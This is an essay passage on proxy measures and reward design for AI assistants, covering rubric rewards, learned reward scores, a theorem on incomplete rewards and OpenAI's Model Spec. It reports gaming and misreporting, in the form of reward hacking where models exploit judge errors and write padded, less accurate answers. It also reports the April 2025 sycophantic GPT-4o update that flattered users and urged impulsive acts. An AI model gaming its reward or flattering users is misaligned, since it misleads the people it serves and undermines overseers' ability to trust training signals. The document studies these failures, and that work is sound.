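Asking for the weights themselves is less reliable. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on choices, such as between condos, that followed random weights, and then asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute. The correlation between the weights it reported and the weights it used was 0.54, rising to 0.74 after further training on accurate reports. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four families of models to choose between two options and name the attribute that had mattered most. The answer matched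 the attribute inferred from the models' other choices 61 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing among the four attributes. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the inference, which predicted the models' choices only 80 percent of the time. A model's account of its weights is therefore useful evidence, but the user should check it against what the model does.

One way to check is to remove a criterion and see what changes. Freedman and Toni either deleted an attribute from both options or set it to the same level for both. The user could ask for a new ranking as if all three flats were equally far from a main road. B would then come first because it is the cheapest, so distance must have put A on top. It is best to do this in a new conversation, so that the assistant doesn't just stick to its earlier answer, and to repeat it with the flats in a different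 order. In Cherep and colleagues' experiment, one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, nearly always chose whichever product came first.

This shows whether a criterion affects the result, but not whether it has the right weight. Someone evaluating the assistant can measure the weight using Buecheler and colleagues' method, by keeping flat B at $1,300 and raising the rent of flat A until the assistant stops preferring it. If the assistant switches when A costs about $200 more, it gives distance the right weight for this user. If it switches only when the gap reaches about $667, it gives distance as much weight as quiet itself.

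Running the same test with decibels in place of distance would show how much the assistant would give up for quiet itself. Comparing the two results would be the missing experiment on proxy bias, as long as the prompt explained how distance affects noise. People may repeat their earlier answers in such a test, but an evaluator can avoid this problem with an assistant by asking each question in a separate conversation.

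The last check is to use a direct measure. The user can visit the best few flats at night with a sound meter app, or ask the current tenants how they sleep. Parents can ask for figures on how much pupils improve at a school, which are closer to what they want to know than average exam results. The new measure should replace the proxy, because keeping both would count the same attribute twice.

### The case for convenient proxies

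An assistant can quickly calculate the distance to a main road for 500 flats, but nobody is going to measure the noise in every bedroom. Distance may therefore be the only practical measure for a first list, though the assistant should avoid a strict cutoff that would exclude flats like C.

Proxies also let the assistant ask fewer questions. Most people asking for a flat don't want to answer twenty, and some couldn't say how many dollars a decibel is worth. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) describes recent work that treats communication between a customer and a recommendation agent as a burden, and makes a joint choice of how much the customer should tell the agent and how varied the agent's suggestions should be. This suggests a sensible compromise for flats, in which the assistant could show A, B and C side by side with one line on why each might suit the user. The user may not have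 thought about which way the bedroom faces until C comes up.

The best argument for using proxies may be that they are easier to verify. Anyone with a map can confirm that a flat is 400 meters from a main road, but an assistant's impression, from photos and reviews, that the flat is "peaceful" is much harder to check. A careful user should usually prefer a stated distance to an unexplained score of 9 out of 10 for quiet. But a flat that far from a main road can still be noisy, so the assistant should report the distance as a distance.

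Picking B instead of C loses the user $200 a month in value. For a two-night stay, the loss is about $13, so distance from the road is a good enough proxy. Over a year's lease, it is $2,400, which easily justifies spending an evening visiting both.

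## When an assistant is trained on a stand-in

A user who finds out that an assistant has measured distance in place of noise can ask for a new ranking. The company that trains the assistant also has to choose what to measure, and a mistake there can affect every answer the assistant gives. This matters most in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers to a request, each answer receives a score, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The company wants answers that help people, but it can't observe whether each of millions of answers does, so it has to choose another attribute to score.

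### Ratings, reward scores and rubrics

The simplest score comes from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. This measures whether they liked the answer when they read it, which is a proxy for whether it helped. A user may well click thumbs-up on a friendly, confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug.

Most training answers never reach a user, so companies also use a learned reward score. They show raters pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict the choice. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

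P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is the reward score. A gap of 1 means that 73 percent of raters would prefer A, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. The score therefore measures how reliably raters prefer an answer, which can differ from how much better the answer is. Suppose 88 percent of raters prefer an answer with its typos fixed, while only 73 percent prefer one with a dangerous dose corrected, because the others don't notice the dose. Fixing the typos then earns twice as much reward.

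A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular request. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual reward as

R = Σ wₖ sₖ / Σ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. This is the additive model again, with only two levels for each attribute. Rubrics are closer to constructed scales than ratings are because, like level descriptions, their criteria can describe directly what makes an answer good. "Gives the correct dose" does so. "Mentions the dose" is a proxy, since a wrong dose would satisfy it.

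The weights often come from labels. In one method, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and gives these labels hand-chosen weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Four optional criteria therefore outweigh an essential one. If a rubric contains just those five criteria, an answer that meets all the optional ones but misses the essential one scores 0.55, and an answer that meets only the essential one scores 0.45. That ranking may occasionally be right, but the labels aren't enough to decide it. Someone has to ask the swing question of whether meeting the four optional criteria is worth more than meeting the essential one.

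### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

A well-known case predates chatbots. American health systems used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that patients who need more care cost more. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health at a large hospital.

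Among patients whose scores were just high enough to mark them automatically for the extra-care program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, largely because they received less care. The researchers calculated that removing the gap in conditions would raise the share of Black patients among those marked for the program from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

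The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so more accurate predictions wouldn't have solved the problem. Giving cost less weight wouldn't have solved it either, because the relation between cost and need differed between the groups, just as tons relate differently to illness for two filters when only one catches the finest particles. The researchers and the manufacturer instead trained a version to predict a mix of health and cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84 percent.

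### Misweighting and optimization

Training an assistant on a stand-in can make the stand-in worse. In the patient program, the stand-in was poor, but using it didn't make it worse because nobody was running up patients' bills to get them into the program.

The city's pollution controls show the difference. Officials who give tons too much weight pay too much for clean air, but each ton they remove still prevents four cases of illness, so they can fix the mistake by lowering the weight. If manufacturers learn how the city scores their products and switch to filters that miss the finest particles, the doctor's estimate of how much illness each ton prevents no longer holds, and officials can't use it to set the right weight.

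Training has the second effect even if nobody intends it, because it favors whatever raises the score. Suppose an assistant has ten units of effort to divide between accuracy, a, and polish, b. The true value of its answer is √a + √b, so each extra unit on either adds less than the one before. An even split is best and gives a value of 2√5, or about 4.47.

If the company includes both qualities in the reward but gives polish twice the weight it deserves, the reward is √a + 2√b. Training then shifts effort until another unit would add the same reward whether it went to accuracy or polish, which happens with 2 units on accuracy and 8 on polish. The true value is 4.24, a loss of 5 percent. If the company rewards polish alone, all ten units go to polish and the true value is 3.16, a loss of 29 percent. Cutting the weight on polish to a tenth wouldn't help in that case, because polish would still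 be the only quality rewarded.

The loss may not show at first. Here is an assistant that starts out accurate but badly presented, and that the company then trains on polish alone:

| Accuracy | Polish | Score (√b) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 1 | 9 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

For the first half of this training, the score and the true value rise together, so a company that checked both would reasonably conclude that polish is a good measure. After that, every step raises the score but makes the answers worse.

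### A theorem about incomplete rewards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that this pattern is quite general. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. The person always benefits from more of any attribute, but resources are limited, so eventually one attribute can increase only if another decreases.

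Their first result is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the reward, and score better, so it wouldn't have settled.

The main theorem is that optimizing any incomplete reward will eventually bring the true value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if total value and total resource use are each sums over the attributes, each further unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. Second, an attribute missing from the reward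 must be able to fall far enough.

The result depends heavily on that last condition. In the polish example, accuracy can't go below zero, so the value never drops below 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration also has a lower limit. A company ranking online content cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. An equal mix gives a total value of 20. Fully optimizing any two gives 14.1, a 29 percent loss, which happens to match the loss from rewarding polish alone. For an assistant, the condition seems most plausible when an answer can be worse than no answer, as with a wrong dose.

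The theorem also assumes that the system optimizes without limit and that the attributes compete. If checking facts made answers both more accurate and better organized, rewarding one quality would improve the other, up to a point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to keep the system from changing anything the reward leaves out, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. This is hard when nobody can list what the reward leaves out, which is usually why it was incomplete. The second is for people to keep revising the reward, each time including the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resources they use. In the table, that means rewarding polish when accuracy has 9 units and polish has 1, and stopping when each has 5. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react. If the system might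 waste resources, it could destroy a great deal of accuracy for a tiny gain in polish, and the safest policy in the model is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome but requires the assumptions of both.

Later research found the same rise and fall in trained models. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that optimizing a learned reward score beyond a certain point lowers the score from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for the true objective. Researchers call this reward hacking. One response is to use several reward models at once, so that a flaw in one has less influence.

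### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

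OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and stresses that their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

Part of this is misweighting. Adding a new signal reduces the old signals' share of the total, even if their weights don't change. If the primary signal had 80 points out of 100 and the new one added 25, the primary signal's share would fall from 80 to 64 percent. (These numbers are invented because OpenAI published no weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.) The rest looks like optimization. A thumbs-down often indicates a bad answer, but a model can also avoid one by agreeing with the user.

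Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. The polish example shows how that can happen. Suppose an assistant starts with 7 units of accuracy and 3 of polish, and the company considers three changes that each move two units from accuracy to polish. Any one of them alone raises the true value from 4.38 to 4.47, but all three together lower it to 4.00.

The tests before launch didn't catch the problem either. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and its small trial with users relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Training had made the model better at earning thumbs-up ratings, so doing well on a test that counted them was weak evidence that it had become more helpful. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive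 signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The managers in Dai and colleagues' experiments similarly gave company records more weight than a vice president's judgment, although the testers' complaint was vaguer than the vice president's score out of 100.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better proxy, since someone who followed the advice a month ago has some idea whether it worked. But it takes longer to measure, and a user who never discovers that the advice was bad will still be satisfied.

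### Models that satisfy the rubric

Rubrics should reduce this problem, because a criterion can require the correct dose even if the user wouldn't notice a wrong one. An early paper, *Rubrics as Rewards*, reported relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, compared with training on a judge's single overall score. But HealthBench also scores answers with physician-written rubrics, so it favors a model that has learned to satisfy rubrics.

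Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for apparent gains that were not real. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. A single judge supplied the reward during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies later checked its decisions. The panel's members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human graders, which is about how well human graders agree with one another.

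The researchers compared a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers the model wrote before training, the cheap judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of criteria, and the expensive one agreed on 92 percent. A company might think 83 percent was good enough.

During training it wasn't. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria the judge had just started to mark as met were rejected by all three panel members.

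| Judge during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These percentages aren't comparable with the 83 percent, which covers all criteria, not just new credits. Their increase matters because it means that, as training went on, a growing share of what the model gained from the cheap judge came from the judge's mistakes. On HealthBench, the model trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the expensive judge was still improving at the end.

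The two judges made the same kinds of errors, though the cheap one made them about seven times as often. In 36 percent of the 53,447 cases where credit was wrongly given, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some of them. In another 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something that wasn't stated in the answer. The rest were loose matches, such as an answer that was on the right topic but lacked the required point. The first kind of error resembles a constructed scale with a level that combines separate outcomes, and splitting the criterion should help.

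A better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers from before and after medical training that used the expensive judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it judged without them. The table shows how the panel's ratings without rubrics changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

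| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This is close to what the theorem predicts. About 90 percent of the weight in the rubrics went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9 percent went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. It's easy to list what a good answer should mention, but impossible to list every way an answer might be misleading or padded. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

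It is tempting to call this misweighting and give the second group of criteria more weight. Mahmoud and colleagues' figures suggest that this wouldn't be enough to reveal the damage. After training, the share of criteria that the model met rose by 14.9 percentage points in the first group and fell by only 2.0 in the second. The second group would need about 88 percent of the weight before the untrained model came out ahead. Most of what got worse was apparently not in the rubrics at all. (Training with different weights would have produced a different model, so new weights might still have prevented some of the damage.)

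The verdict without rubrics also comes from models, and the researchers checked the panel against human graders only on individual criteria. They also ran each training setup only once. Some patients might prefer the longer answers. But the judges rated factual correctness lower as well as conciseness, so a preference for short answers can't easily explain the whole result. Overall quality fell less in science, by 0.31 points with the expensive judge and 1.65 with the cheap one.

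Mahmoud and colleagues decide when to stop training by having the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measuring how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. The gap between the two likelihoods narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's rubric score peaked, whereas the training judge's score kept climbing until the end or very near it. The gap can therefore be used to detect when the model has started to exploit the judge, and measuring it takes little compute. Because it follows the panel's rubric score, it can't be used to detect problems the rubric doesn't cover.

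Other researchers change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which may make it harder for the model to exploit the wording of a particular criterion. But a quality that no criterion mentions is still missing at every step. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria and their weights during training in response to the model's errors. Of the three, it comes closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, because it can add a missing quality to the rubric if someone or something detects the error.

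### Instructions as evidence of what people want

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to serve what people value, within firm limits and under human oversight, and to treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. In decision analysis terms, carrying out an instruction is a proxy attribute, and what the person values is the fundamental objective.

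The word "ordinarily" matters because the relation can fail. Someone who asks for the flat farthest from a main road probably wants quiet, but in the earlier example the quietest flat was right beside the road. The Spec also has a new section on context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. Context is a second proxy for the same objective. The model should use both proxies to estimate what the person wants, as the city should use both tons and concentration to estimate illness.

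*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval." The second fault fairly describes what training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings encouraged in April 2025.

OpenAI, however, treats instructions as more than a proxy for a person's wishes. It also values the person's control over the decision in itself, much as some officials might object to putting poison in the air even if nobody breathes it. An instruction therefore deserves more weight than its value as evidence alone would justify. If instructions were only a proxy, a model that could predict a person's wishes well enough should ignore the instruction and act on the prediction. In OpenAI's view, that model would be putting its own judgment in place of the person's. A model may point out that a user could regret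 sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat a forecast of regret as a decision the user has already made. Similarly, the assistant should tell the flat hunter about the quiet flat by the road and let them choose.

OpenAI still has to turn the Spec into reward signals. The version in force in April 2025 already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI was considering whether answers followed it when choosing those signals. The company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. A constructed scale that described only its best and worst levels would have the same fault, since most cases people need help with fall in between.
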